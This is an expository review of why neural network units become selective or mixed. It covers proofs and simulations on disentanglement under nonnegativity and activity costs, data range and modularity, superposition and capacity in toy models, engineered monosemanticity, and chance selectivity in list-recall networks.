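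In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved that selective solutions have a lower loss than mixed ones in some simple networks. The proof concerns factors, which are properties of the input that vary separately, such as an object's size and its colour. It requires that a layer's activations cannot be negative and that large activations are penalised, since neurons' firing rates cannot be negative and firing uses energy. Under these constraints, the linear code that represents independent factors with the smallest penalty gives each unit at most one factor.

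### Why mixing costs extra

Take two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, each uniform between −1 and 1. A unit that carries a mixture of them has the activation

z = m₁e₁ + m₂e₂ + b,

where b is a constant called the bias. The mixture can fall as low as −(|m₁| + |m₂|), because independent factors sometimes reach their least favourable values together. The bias therefore has to be at least |m₁| + |m₂| to keep the activation from going negative, and any more would waste energy. Each factor has a variance of 1/3, so the mean squared activation is

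(m₁² + m₂²)/3 + (|m₁| + |m₂|)² = (4/3)(m₁² + m₂²) + 2|m₁||m₂|.

The first term on the right depends only on the strength of the signal. The second is the penalty for mixing, and it is zero only if m₁ or m₂ is zero.

For example, a unit that computes 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ needs a bias of 1.4 and has a mean squared activation of about 2.29. A unit that carries e₁ alone, at the same signal strength, needs a bias of 1 and has a mean squared activation of about 1.33. A layer needs two units to carry both factors. Two units that carry one factor each have a total mean squared activation of 2.67, compared with 4.59 for the mixed unit and a partner that computes 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂.

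If activations could be negative, no unit would need a bias. Both pairs would then cost 0.67, and the network could rotate its code without penalty. In this example, the nonnegativity constraint creates the privileged basis, and the activity cost favours codes that align with it. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) similarly describes energy costs as removing the freedom to rescale a code, and nonnegativity as removing the freedom to rotate it.

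Whittington and colleagues proved the result for any number of independent factors with equal variance and the same symmetric range. Their first theorem compares layers with the same total variance, so a layer can reach the minimum by carrying one factor and ignoring the rest. Theorem 2 rules this out because the network receives a mixture of the factors, and a linear read-out must reconstruct that mixture exactly from the layer's activations. The theorem also fixes the sum of the squared read-out weights. Otherwise, the network could keep halving every activation and doubling every read-out weight without changing its output.

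Theorem 2 also assumes that the factors enter the mixture along perpendicular directions and with equal strength. This is roughly true of random mixtures that contain many more measurements than factors. Under these assumptions, in the code that minimises the activity cost, each unit represents at most one factor and every factor has at least one unit, even though the network receives the factors only as a mixture.

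The theorem does not limit how many units can carry a factor. Four units that each carry a factor at half strength have exactly the same total activity cost as one unit that carries it at full strength.

### What the simulations found

To test the theory, Whittington and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 188 linear units to turn one mixture of six factors into another. They added penalties for negative activations, large activations and large weights. They measured how much of each unit's information about the factors concerned the factor it encoded most strongly. Networks trained with all three penalties developed separate groups of units for the six factors. When any one penalty was removed, some units encoded a mixture of factors.

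Deeper networks with ReLU units behaved similarly. When the inputs were a linear mixture of the factors, all five hidden layers separated them. When the researchers cubed the inputs, the factors stayed mixed in the early layers and separated only in the later ones. This makes sense if the early layers first have to undo the cubing, since the theory applies to a layer whose activations are linear in the factors. The researchers also found separation in autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input through a small middle layer.

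A sparsity penalty on the sum of absolute activations did not separate the factors at any strength tested. A calculation with two uniform factors, e₁ and e₂, shows why. If activations can be negative, two units that carry e₁ and e₂ separately have a total mean absolute activation of 1. Two units that carry (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2 have a total of 0.94, so the penalty slightly favours mixing.

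That result depends on the factors being uniform. If both factors are instead usually zero and never active together, then whenever one of them equals 1, the total absolute activation is 1 for the separate units and 1.41 for the mixed units. A sparsity penalty therefore tends to make units selective for single factors, but only if those factors are themselves sparse. This is probably why the simulations do not conflict with Olshausen and Field's model, since any particular edge is missing from most patches of a photograph.

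### The correction to Theorem 2

The version of Theorem 2 published in 2023 was wrong as stated. Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted an error in the proof, and Whittington and colleagues have since corrected it. The published theorem required the read-out weights to have a finite norm, but the norm must be fixed. If it is only finite, no code minimises activity, because the network can always shrink its activations further and enlarge its weights to compensate.

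More seriously, the theorem omitted the requirement that activations be linear in the factors. The corrected appendix gives a counterexample with two uniform factors and four units. Let u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. One unit outputs u when u is positive and zero otherwise, and another outputs −u when u is negative and zero otherwise. The other two units do the same for v. Subtracting one unit from its partner recovers u or v exactly, and no unit needs a bias because each is zero over half the range.

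All four units respond to both factors, yet their total mean squared activation is 2/3, the lowest that any code for this problem can achieve, linear or not. The best linear code with the same read-out norm has a total of 4/3.

However, the counterexample does not show that mixing is better, because splitting e₁ and e₂ themselves into positive and negative halves also takes four units, with the same read-out norm and the same cost of 2/3. Once units can be inactive over part of the range, the activity cost in this example favours neither mixed nor separate units.

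That matters because ReLU units output zero over part of the range. The corrected theorem covers the linear networks in the simulations but not the ReLU networks, which separated their factors anyway. The ReLU units may have stayed above zero for most inputs and so behaved almost linearly, or training may have reached solutions with separate factors more easily than mixed solutions with the same activity cost. The simulations do not distinguish these explanations. Whittington and colleagues now describe their evidence for nonlinear codes as purely empirical.

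### Which combinations occur matters more than correlation

Factors in real data are rarely independent. Large animals tend to be grey, for example. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out when the most energy-efficient code separates the factors in any dataset, whether or not they are independent.

Their answer follows from the role of the bias. Mixing is expensive because the bias has to cover the case in which both factors push the unit down as far as they can. If that combination never occurs, a mixed unit needs a smaller bias and may be cheaper than two separate ones. For two uncorrelated factors with symmetric ranges, mixing saves energy if

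b² < b₁² + b₂²,

where b is the bias of the mixed unit and b₁ and b₂ are the biases of the separate units that would replace it.

The three small datasets below show that the correlation between two factors doesn't reliably predict whether separate or mixed units have the lower activity cost. Each dataset contains four possible pairs of values for the two factors. The costs are the total mean squared activations for two separate units and for two mixed units that carry (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2, each with the smallest possible bias.

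| Pairs of values in the data | Correlation | Separate units | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), equally common | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| The same four pairs, but the first two make up 80% of the data | 0.6 | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), equally common | 0 | 3 | 2 |

In the second dataset, the factors are strongly correlated, but separate units have a lower activity cost than mixed units because all four combinations of extreme values occur. In the third dataset, the factors are uncorrelated but never extreme at the same time, and mixed units have the lower activity cost.

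The general condition covers every possible way of mixing the factors. Measure each factor sⱼ from its mean, and reverse its sign if necessary so that its minimum is no further from the mean than its maximum. The cheapest linear code then separates the factors if and only if, for every set of mixing weights w that involves more than one factor,

(min Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)².

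"Min" means the lowest value in the data, and the angle brackets mean an average. The left side combines the squared bias of the mixed unit with the effect of correlations, while the right side adds up the squared biases of the separate units. If any choice of w violates the inequality, the optimal code contains at least some mixed units. The condition does not depend on the strength of the weight penalty. The factors separate whenever every pair of them reaches all four combinations of its extreme values, but this simpler condition is not necessary.

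In one demonstration, removing a single data point changed the best linear code from one that kept factors in separate units to one that mixed them. Dorrell and colleagues then tested whether nonlinear networks did the same. They gave a network with 25 ReLU units a nine-by-nine image containing one bright pixel. The network had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and where it lay within that region. With penalties on activity and weights, some hidden units responded only to the region and others only to the position within it. Without the penalties, the units responded to a mix of both.

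The researchers next removed some combinations of region and position from the training data. Removing combinations from one corner of the range soon produced mixed units, although removing a single corner point was not enough. Removing combinations along the diagonals had much less effect, as did adding extra copies of the diagonal examples to create a correlation. The researchers found similar patterns in a nonlinear autoencoder and in a network trained on realistic images. The image network used heavily restricted activation values instead of an activity cost.

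In recurrent networks, the combinations occur over time. Dorrell and colleagues tested the theory in this setting by training networks to produce two waves at once. If the waves are cos t and cos 2t, the second is at its maximum whenever the first is at its minimum, so the two are never at their lowest together, and the theory predicts mixed units. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, every combination eventually comes arbitrarily close to occurring, and the theory predicts separate units. Both linear and ReLU networks matched these predictions.

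In another experiment, linear recurrent networks tracked their own position and their displacement from a reward as they moved through simulated rooms. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in others it was always in one of two places. The networks represented position and displacement in separate units even when most rooms limited the reward to two places. Units mixed position and displacement only when every room had this limit, so that some combinations of the two never occurred.

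The theory emphasises extreme combinations because it assumes perfect reconstruction. Taken literally, it implies that one example in a billion could decide how the whole layer is organised, which is implausible. Dorrell and colleagues tried a dataset with four corners, one of which made up only 1 per cent of the examples. The network reconstructed that corner and used separate units when errors were penalised heavily, but reconstructed it badly and mixed the factors when the penalty was lighter. Ordinary training nearly always leaves some error, so the combinations that matter are probably those common enough to affect the loss.

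A researcher who does not know every factor that a network represents could mistake a perfectly selective unit for a mixed one. The researchers trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit responded to only one object. When they analysed the units using the positions of just two objects, the units for the third object appeared to respond to both of the others.

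### How much of this applies to ordinary training

Dorrell and colleagues point out that two of their constraints have counterparts in ordinary networks. ReLU units cannot have negative activations, and weight decay, a standard addition to training, penalises large weights. But ordinary training lacks the most important constraint, a penalty on activity, so these counterparts don't show that ordinary networks are under the same pressure.

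Weight costs alone do not favour separate units over mixed ones. In the first example, one mixed unit had weights of 0.8 and −0.6, and the other had weights of 0.6 and 0.8. Their squares add up to 2, the same as for two separate units with weights of 1. The read-out weight cost is also the same, because the two factors occupy perpendicular directions in both cases. In the proof, only the activity cost makes the separate code better, and standard training does not normally include an explicit one. In the simulations, networks without it had mixed units. Some methods have a substitute, such as the term in a variational autoencoder's loss that restrains activity, but developers of large models usually have to add sparsity deliberately.

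The proof that factors separate when all extreme combinations occur holds if the activity cost sums squared activations, or activations raised to any other power above 1. For an L1 penalty, which is the plain sum of activations, it shows only that separate units incur no larger a penalty than mixed ones, so factors may still share units.

The earlier theorems assume that factors enter the network in perpendicular directions, but in real inputs these directions overlap. Changing an object's size and changing its brightness, for example, may alter many of the same pixels. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the necessary and sufficient conditions to any linear mixture from which the factors can be recovered. When the directions overlap, weight costs are no longer neutral, because they favour similar codes for factors that enter in similar directions. Depending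 on how this interacts with the range of the data, overlap can make a network mix factors it would otherwise separate, or the reverse.

In the same paper, Dorrell and colleagues also examine whether the responses of single units are meaningful in an optimal network. They show that if the units' responses differ enough from one another, any rotation of the code would make some activation negative, so all the best networks contain the same set of responses, merely assigned to different units. If the responses overlap too much, a rotated code with different-looking units can be equally good. This result is useful for studying single units, but it does not imply that those units are narrowly tuned. Many of the paper's results also rely on having more units than data points, whereas large networks usually have fewer.

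### One factor per unit is not one item per unit

A unit can encode a single factor perfectly and still be nothing like a grandmother cell. For example, a unit with activation e₁ + 1, where e₁ is an object's size on a scale from −1 to 1, is active for every object except the very smallest. If we treat the largest tenth of objects as a class, the unit's mean activation is 1.9 for that class and 0.9 for all other objects, so its class selectivity index is only 0.36. For the middle tenth, the index is 0.

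Allowing units to fall silent makes them somewhat more selective, but not much. Dorrell and colleagues found the cheapest nonnegative code for one variable when the code could be nonlinear and a linear read-out had to recover the variable's value. For a variable that is rarely zero, such as a uniform one, the best code has "ON" units that respond to high values and "OFF" units that respond to low ones. No unit specialises in a narrow band of values. For a variable I that is never negative, the OFF units disappear once

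P(I = 0) > ⟨I⟩² / ⟨I²⟩.

For a variable that is uniform between 0 and 1 whenever it is not zero, this happens if the variable is zero more than 3/7 of the time. The remaining units are silent when the property is absent and respond in proportion to it when it is present.

A factor corresponds to an item if the factor is simply whether that item is present. Suppose that I equals 1 when a bus is in view and 0 otherwise, and that buses appear with probability p. The right-hand side of the condition is then p²/p, or p, so the OFF units disappear if buses appear less than half the time. The remaining unit switches on for buses and is silent otherwise. If buses and other objects can appear in every combination, the linear theory also favours keeping them in separate units. Activity costs can therefore favour grandmother-cell-like units, provided that the next layer needs information about whether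 particular items are present rather than the size of some continuous quantity.

When only one item appears at a time, the pressure comes instead from the need to tell items apart. Whittington and colleagues proved that if a linear read-out with fixed total squared weights must identify a set of equally common categories, the nonnegative code with the least activity gives each unit at most one category. Because the categories never occur together, mixing two in a unit need not increase activity, but it makes them harder to tell apart. If two categories have the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), the squared weights needed to recover them add up to 2. If the patterns are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the total squared activity is the same but the squared weights add up to 25.5. For a given level of activity, perpendicular patterns need the smallest weights, and nonnegative patterns are perpendicular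 only if they share no active units, so the code with the least activity gives each category its own units.

This theorem is stronger than the one for continuous factors in that the counterexample with silent units does not affect it, because any code is linear in the categories when each category has a fixed pattern. The researchers suggest that the theorem could explain the grandmother-like cells that Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded in people. They add that the theorem implies dedicated units only for concepts the network has to read out, not for every concept an observer could name.

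Their test of the category theorem was very simple, however. An autoencoder with ten units in its middle layer learned six categories, each with a single noiseless example. It separated them when all the constraints were present, and also when the researchers used a sparsity penalty instead, as one would expect for categories that are usually absent. But with one example per category, recognising a category is the same as recognising an item. A real category has many members, and the differences between them are also factors that a network may need to represent.

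AlexNet's last hidden layer has more units than there are classes, and it feeds an output layer that must identify a single class. If the category theorem applied directly, that hidden layer should contain units dedicated to single classes, but Gale and colleagues found none that separated one class from all the others. This does not refute the theorem, because AlexNet was trained without an explicit activity cost and photographs of the same class vary enormously. But it suggests that having to identify categories is not enough to produce grandmother-cell-like units in an ordinary image classifier, even with plenty of ReLU units available.

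## The view that a shortage of units works against selectivity

The theorems about activity costs assume that a layer has at least one unit for every factor. Large networks may not meet that condition. A language model could lower its loss by representing thousands of people, towns and chemical compounds, along with the features it needs for grammar, but one of its layers may have far fewer units than that. When features outnumber units, the network must either leave some features out or use the same units for several of them, so a shortage of units would be a pressure against selectivity.

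The best-known version of this argument is in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used artificial data with features they had chosen to train networks small enough to inspect weight by weight.

### Compressing many features into few dimensions

The input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so raising S makes the features rarer. The network compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild x from it:

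h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the compressed layer. The loss is the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

Before the bias and the ReLU, the output for feature i is

wᵢ · h = |wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ(wᵢ · wⱼ)xⱼ.

The first term is the signal. The second is interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with wᵢ. The ReLU removes interference that makes the total negative. A negative bias can remove small positive interference, but it also weakens the signal.

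In one experiment, the network had to fit 20 features into five dimensions, and each feature was 30 per cent less important than the one before. When every feature was always active, the network gave the five most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other 15. A network without the ReLU does the same however rare the features are. With the ReLU, the network kept more features as they became rarer, by letting their directions overlap. The less important features shared dimensions first, initially in opposed pairs, and the most important ones gradually did so too as features became rarer still. The results were much the same with 80 features in 20 dimensions.

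### Two opposed features in one dimension

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, in which a network has one dimension for two features. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network gives them the weights 1 and −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

This works perfectly if at most one feature is active. If both are active, they cancel and the network outputs two zeros. That happens with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p². The alternative is to store the first feature alone and always output zero for the second, with an expected error of p. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever p is below 1/2. For features present in 1 per cent of inputs, the errors are 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without. (If the network instead outputs the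 dropped feature's average value, the break-even point falls to 1/3.)

Adding the importance weights shows which features are worth keeping. Sharing now costs (I₁ + I₂)p² and dropping the second feature costs I₂p, so sharing is better if

I₂ / I₁ > p / (1 − p).

If each feature is present in one input out of 10, the second must be at least a ninth as important as the first to be represented. If each is present in one input out of 100, the second need only be a ninety-ninth as important.

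The cancellation is a small-scale instance of the superposition catastrophe. Bowers and his colleagues and the Anthropic researchers therefore agree about what goes wrong when features share units, but they differ over how often it happens. A network that must recall seven words always has several items active at once, whereas two rare features hardly ever occur together.

Vocabulary size also matters in the word-list experiments. In lists of seven, each word appears in 23 per cent of lists when the vocabulary is 30 words, but in only about 2 per cent when it is 300, and 300 words also outnumber the hidden units. Both differences should favour sharing units between words, and the 2014 networks and Martin's simple recurrent networks did have fewer word units with the larger vocabulary. But this is weak support for the capacity view, because B-sel is harder to satisfy when a unit has to separate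 one word from 299 others instead of 29.

### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned the idea of sharing a dimension into a number. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. Capacity is 1 when the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others and falls as other directions overlap with it. A dropped feature has a capacity of 0. The capacities in a layer can never add up to more than its number of dimensions.

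For the opposed pair, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. The numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1² + (−1)² = 2, so each feature has a capacity of 1/2 and together they fill the dimension. Three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane have a capacity of 2/3 each. But capacity describes only the geometry. Two features with the *same* direction would also have a capacity of 1/2 each, even though no later layer could separate them.

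Scherlis and colleagues then ask how a network with the lowest possible loss would divide a fixed amount of capacity among features. The most important features each get a dimension to themselves, because even then, extra capacity would reduce the loss more for them than for the others. Features of middling importance share dimensions. If two features share, a little more capacity must reduce the loss equally for both, since otherwise moving some from one to the other would lower the loss. The least important features get no capacity, because representing them would reduce the loss too little.

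The researchers solved this exactly for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, y = Σvᵢxᵢ², with fewer squared hidden units than features. Here vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the features are independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The expected loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ(|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)².

The first sum measures how far each feature is from its correct strength, and the second measures interference. Here k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature with unit variance. It is 3 for a bell curve and much higher for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. When features are rare, errors in strength therefore count for more relative to interference, which favours sharing units between features.

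If k is above 3, the network gives a feature its own dimension when vᵢ > λ and drops it when vᵢ < 2λ/(k − 1). The threshold λ is the value that makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. If k is 3 or less, sharing never helps. The table below applies these formulas to six features in three dimensions. Five features have an importance of 1, and the importance of the sixth varies. Active features take values spread evenly over a range centred on zero.

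| How often each feature is active | Kurtosis | Sixth feature dropped if importance is below | Own dimension if importance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 6 | 0.53 | 1.56 |
| 10% | 18 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
| 1% | 180 | 0.02 | 2.46 |

Rarity mainly keeps unimportant features from being dropped. It has less effect on the most important features, because a feature 2.5 times as important as the others keeps its own dimension however rare they all become. But that result is specific to this network. When Scherlis and colleagues also retrained the Anthropic network on six features in three dimensions, a feature could share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest. Its capacity stayed close to 1/2 over a large range of settings, presumably because the features formed opposed pairs.

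Even the rule that common features get dedicated dimensions has an exception. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Tom McGrath for a version of the Anthropic network without a bias. In that version, when two common and important features share a single dimension, they can end up pointing the same way, so the network stores their sum.

This works against grandmother cells in particular. A single person or object appears in very few inputs, so the average loss rises little if the network drops that feature or has it share a dimension with others. The features most likely to get their own dimensions are common properties that matter for many predictions.

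### What the 2026 theory adds

Recent papers have proved some of the experimental findings. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, studied almost the same network as Elhage and colleagues, with equally important features, no bias, and an odd power such as the cube in place of the ReLU. Cubing filters interference much as the ReLU does, reducing 0.1 to 0.001 while leaving a signal of 1 unchanged.

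Suppose the layer has d dimensions, each feature is active with probability p, and the output function raises its input to the power m. Compared with outputting nothing, a code with perpendicular directions lowers the loss by an amount proportional to pd. If there are more than dᵐ features and p is below about 1/dᵐ, the best overlapping code lowers it by an amount proportional to pdᵐ. With m = 3 and d = 10, the overlapping code's reduction is roughly 100 times as large, ignoring constants. For features that are nearly always active and whose values roughly follow a bell curve, the advantage is at most a constant factor.

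Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, asked how many features can be active at once before the ReLU network can no longer identify which ones they are. If on-off features activate at random and their directions are suitably spread, the limit is of the order of d/log n, where n is the total number of features. If the network must correctly identify *every* combination of a given size, the guaranteed number falls to the order of √d. The limit is higher for random combinations because they seldom contain many directions that interfere in the same way.

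They also argue that a layer with many more features than units can't have a grandmother cell for every feature. This follows from counting, but it shows only that some features must lack a dedicated unit. A layer could still have hundreds of dedicated units and use the rest to represent the other features, and the allocation rule would lead us to expect something like this.

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) proved that when the capacities in the Anthropic network add up to the number of dimensions, the features fall into groups, each with a separate subspace, and interfere only within their own group. In their illustration, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a third axis. Rock, paper and scissors each have a capacity of 2/3, and heads and tails each have 1/2, which adds up to 3, the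 number of dimensions.

They also distinguish two reasons for features to overlap. Marine biology and abstract algebra might share dimensions to save space, since they rarely come up together. The days of the week might share dimensions because their arrangement represents their order. If so, a wider layer would reduce the first kind of sharing but not necessarily the second.

### From directions to units

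All these results concern directions in the hidden layer rather than individual units. The only ReLU in the basic Anthropic network is at the output, so the hidden layer has no privileged basis and can be rotated without changing the output. A feature could therefore have a dimension to itself and still be spread over every hidden unit.

The hidden layer of the network that Scherlis and colleagues solved can also be rotated without changing the output. Its units square their inputs, but the output is the sum of those squares, which is the squared length of Wx and stays the same under rotation. A capacity of 1 therefore means that a feature has a dedicated direction, but not necessarily a unit along that direction. If two features overlap, so that wᵢ · wⱼ isn't zero, at least one unit must have a nonzero weight for both, because the product is a sum over units.

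With a ReLU on the hidden units, one unit can no longer represent both features of the opposed pair. A unit that computes ReLU(f₁ − f₂) outputs zero both when only the second feature is present and when neither is. The network needs another unit to compute ReLU(f₂ − f₁), and each unit then responds to only one feature.

A layer with fewer ReLU units than features cannot give each feature its own unit. It can still represent the features with combinations of units. For example, four units can represent six on-off features if each feature activates a different pair of units. Each unit then responds to three features. The next layer can identify a feature by adding the activations of its two units, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. When only one feature is active, the result is 1 for that feature and 0 for the other five. But if the feature for units 1 and 2 and the feature for units 3 and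 4 are active together, all four units switch on and the result is 1 for all six features.

Units like these are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, whereas a monosemantic unit responds to one. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can also compute with overlapping features, for example by finding the absolute values of more inputs than they have hidden units. Networks seem able to overlap fewer features when computing them than when storing them. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of logical tasks, m units can compute at most about m²/log m new features, while the number a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. Both limits are far above one feature per unit.

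### Equal losses with very different units

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tested a hidden ReLU layer that could be as wide as they liked, because the data was compressed before reaching it. The data had 512 features, each active in one input out of 64, so about eight were active at a time. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers, which went into the hidden layer, and the output had to recover all 512 features.

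They scored each unit by activating one feature at a time and dividing the unit's highest activation by the sum of its activations for all the features. They counted a unit as monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999. This is a strict test, because the unit's activations for the other 511 features must add up to less than about a thousandth of its activation for the preferred one.

Networks with 1,024 hidden units, twice the number of features, reached the same loss at different learning rates but with very different units. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic unit each and five had two. The remaining four features had units that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. At low learning rates, many units responded to a large fraction of the features. The researchers suspect that the networks settled into separate minima, since the units changed little once the loss levelled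 off.

Describing the losses as "the same" is a slight simplification, because in one comparison the more monosemantic networks had a slightly lower loss. In a second task, where the features could be negative and the network had to recover their absolute values, the more monosemantic networks clearly did better. Selective solutions may therefore have a small advantage in some tasks when units are plentiful. In the first task, though, the learning rate influenced the units far more than any difference in loss did.

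The selective units had moderately negative biases, and the mixed ones had slightly positive biases. A unit that reads one feature from the 64 compressed numbers also receives interference from other features, and a negative bias keeps it inactive unless the input is strong. Jermyn and colleagues used this to steer training by starting the biases at about −1, so that no unit was active, and letting weight decay slowly raise them until learning could begin. In the first task, networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with no increase in loss.

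Their score probably makes these units look more like grandmother cells than they are. It presents one feature at a time, whereas about eight were active in a normal input, and several features together can produce a signal like that of an absent feature. Jermyn and colleagues found that when a feature had two units, the pair helped the network detect whether the feature was present. A worst-case measure such as B-sel, applied to normal inputs, could show much lower selectivity.

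Mixed units also remained in the most selective networks. About 64 of them, as many as there were input dimensions, responded to most features and together made a linear adjustment to the output. A shortage of units cannot explain these mixed units, because hundreds of others in the layer contributed almost nothing.

Adding hidden units produced more monosemantic units, and a layer with slightly more units than features had room for at least one monosemantic unit per feature. Extra width stopped helping when more than about an eighth of the features were active at once. Beyond that point, active features outnumbered input dimensions, and the units became less monosemantic.

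### Why polysemantic units do not prove superposition

Polysemantic units are common in language models. As *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* recounts, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 units of the older GPT-2, and only 5,203 of them captured more than half of the variation in their unit's activity. Polysemanticity is an observation about what one unit responds to, and superposition is one possible explanation of it, so this result alone doesn't show that GPT-2 has too few units.

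The simplest counterexample is a rotation. If two features each have their own unit, rotating the code by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both features. The features' directions are still perpendicular, and the layer has exactly as many dimensions as it needs. Showing superposition requires evidence that the directions overlap and that later computation can still recover the features. Showing that the layer holds more features than it has dimensions also requires counting the features.

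Some tasks call for mixed units even when there are few features. To multiply two numbers, a network can use the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

A network with four ReLU units learned to approximate a function of two inputs, x and y. Each unit responded to a combination of x and y and so looked polysemantic, even though the network had more units than inputs. A unit may also represent a mixture of two features because they are strongly correlated in the data.

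Training may also fail to separate features even when a network has enough units to do so. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes networks trained to compute absolute values or to detect whether two conditions both held. These networks had enough units to solve the task perfectly with one feature per unit. The very wide ones reached zero loss every time but still had polysemantic units. Chance overlaps in the initial weights can produce such units in networks with spare capacity.

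Units that mix features are more likely to last when the features are rare. If two features almost never occur together, a unit that can't distinguish their combinations rarely causes an error, so training puts little pressure on the network to separate them. This applies whether or not units are scarce, so rare features tend to produce polysemantic units in both narrow and wide layers, though for different reasons.

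According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. The toy networks show that a shortage of units can produce mixed units, and this probably happens at least sometimes in large models. But researchers usually don't know which features a large model represents or how many there are, so they can't directly check whether the features outnumber the units.

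### What should happen as layers widen

*Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* gives the simplest version of the prediction. If a layer has more units than features, activation functions that act on each unit separately should strongly favour giving features their own units. If it has fewer, at least some features cannot have their own. Widening a layer should therefore produce more selective units if the data and task stay the same.

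The allocation rule suggests that the speed of this change depends on how many moderately useful features there are. The table applies the formula from Scherlis and colleagues to features with a kurtosis of 18, which corresponds to being active a tenth of the time. In the middle column, each feature is 10 per cent less important than the one before. In the last column, importance is proportional to 1/rank, so the hundredth feature is a hundredth as important as the first. Both columns assume an unlimited supply of features.

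| Dimensions in the layer | Dedicated dimensions, importance falls 10% per feature | Dedicated dimensions, importance proportional to 1/rank |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 13 | about 8 |
| 100 | about 93 | about 41 |
| 1,000 | about 993 | about 412 |

In the first case, about 20 features share seven dimensions at any width, and every additional dimension goes to a single feature. In the second, a widening layer adds new features almost as fast as it separates old ones, so the share of dimensions dedicated to a single feature stays at about 41 per cent. If real data resemble the second case, a layer could grow enormously and still consist mostly of shared dimensions.

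These predictions are about dimensions, and they apply to units only if features line up with units. The networks that Jermyn and colleagues trained at low learning rates show that ample width does not guarantee this. Once every feature has its own unit, there is no shortage, and further units might be duplicates, stay idle or respond to mixtures of features. Idle units and those that respond to mixtures could lower the *share* of selective units, but the capacity argument gives no reason for the *number* of selective units to fall. If selective units are most numerous at an intermediate width, as some experiments have found, the decline in wider layers must have another cause.

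## The view that selective units are by-products of chance and initial weights

Whether units are selective or mixed may depend on chance rather than on any of the reasons proposed by the three previous views. Training starts from random weights, and in a layer of several hundred units, these alone will make some units respond much more to one item than to any other. A researcher who examines only the trained network could attribute this selectivity to the task, even though it was there before training. Chance can also matter during training if learning strengthens an accidental match between a unit and an item.

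### Selective units before training

Martin measured selectivity in his list-recall networks before training them. One untrained network had a unit with a B-sel of 0.498, just below the 2014 cut-off for a localist unit and higher than any unit in his trained networks. Networks with larger starting weights averaged 20.5 word units before training and 22.2 afterwards.

Those averages appear to combine the two vocabularies, so a change in the larger one could be hard to see. Training could also have removed some selective units and created others, leaving the total about the same. Even so, because the totals before and after training are similar, the number of word units in these trained networks is not evidence that training pressures favour them.

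To estimate roughly how many word units would arise by chance, suppose a unit's activations for N words are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest activation then exceeds the second highest by more than t with probability (1 − t)ᴺ. For 30 words and Martin's cut-off of 0.1, this is 0.9³⁰, or 4.2 per cent. Including units that switch off for a word roughly doubles the figure, which gives about 17 word units in a layer of 200. Martin's trained networks with smaller starting weights averaged 14.4 when they learned single words and 17.6 when they learned lists of seven. The close match is partly luck, since real activations are neither independent nor evenly spread.

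With 300 words, the same calculation predicts almost no word units, because the top two of 300 values are nearly always close together. Martin suggests this is one reason his networks had far fewer word units with the larger vocabulary. He also considers a functional explanation, that a network with few words to store could have room for selective units that merely duplicate what other units represent, while with 300 words those units must be used for something else. The first explanation is simpler and predicts a drop without assuming anything about the task.

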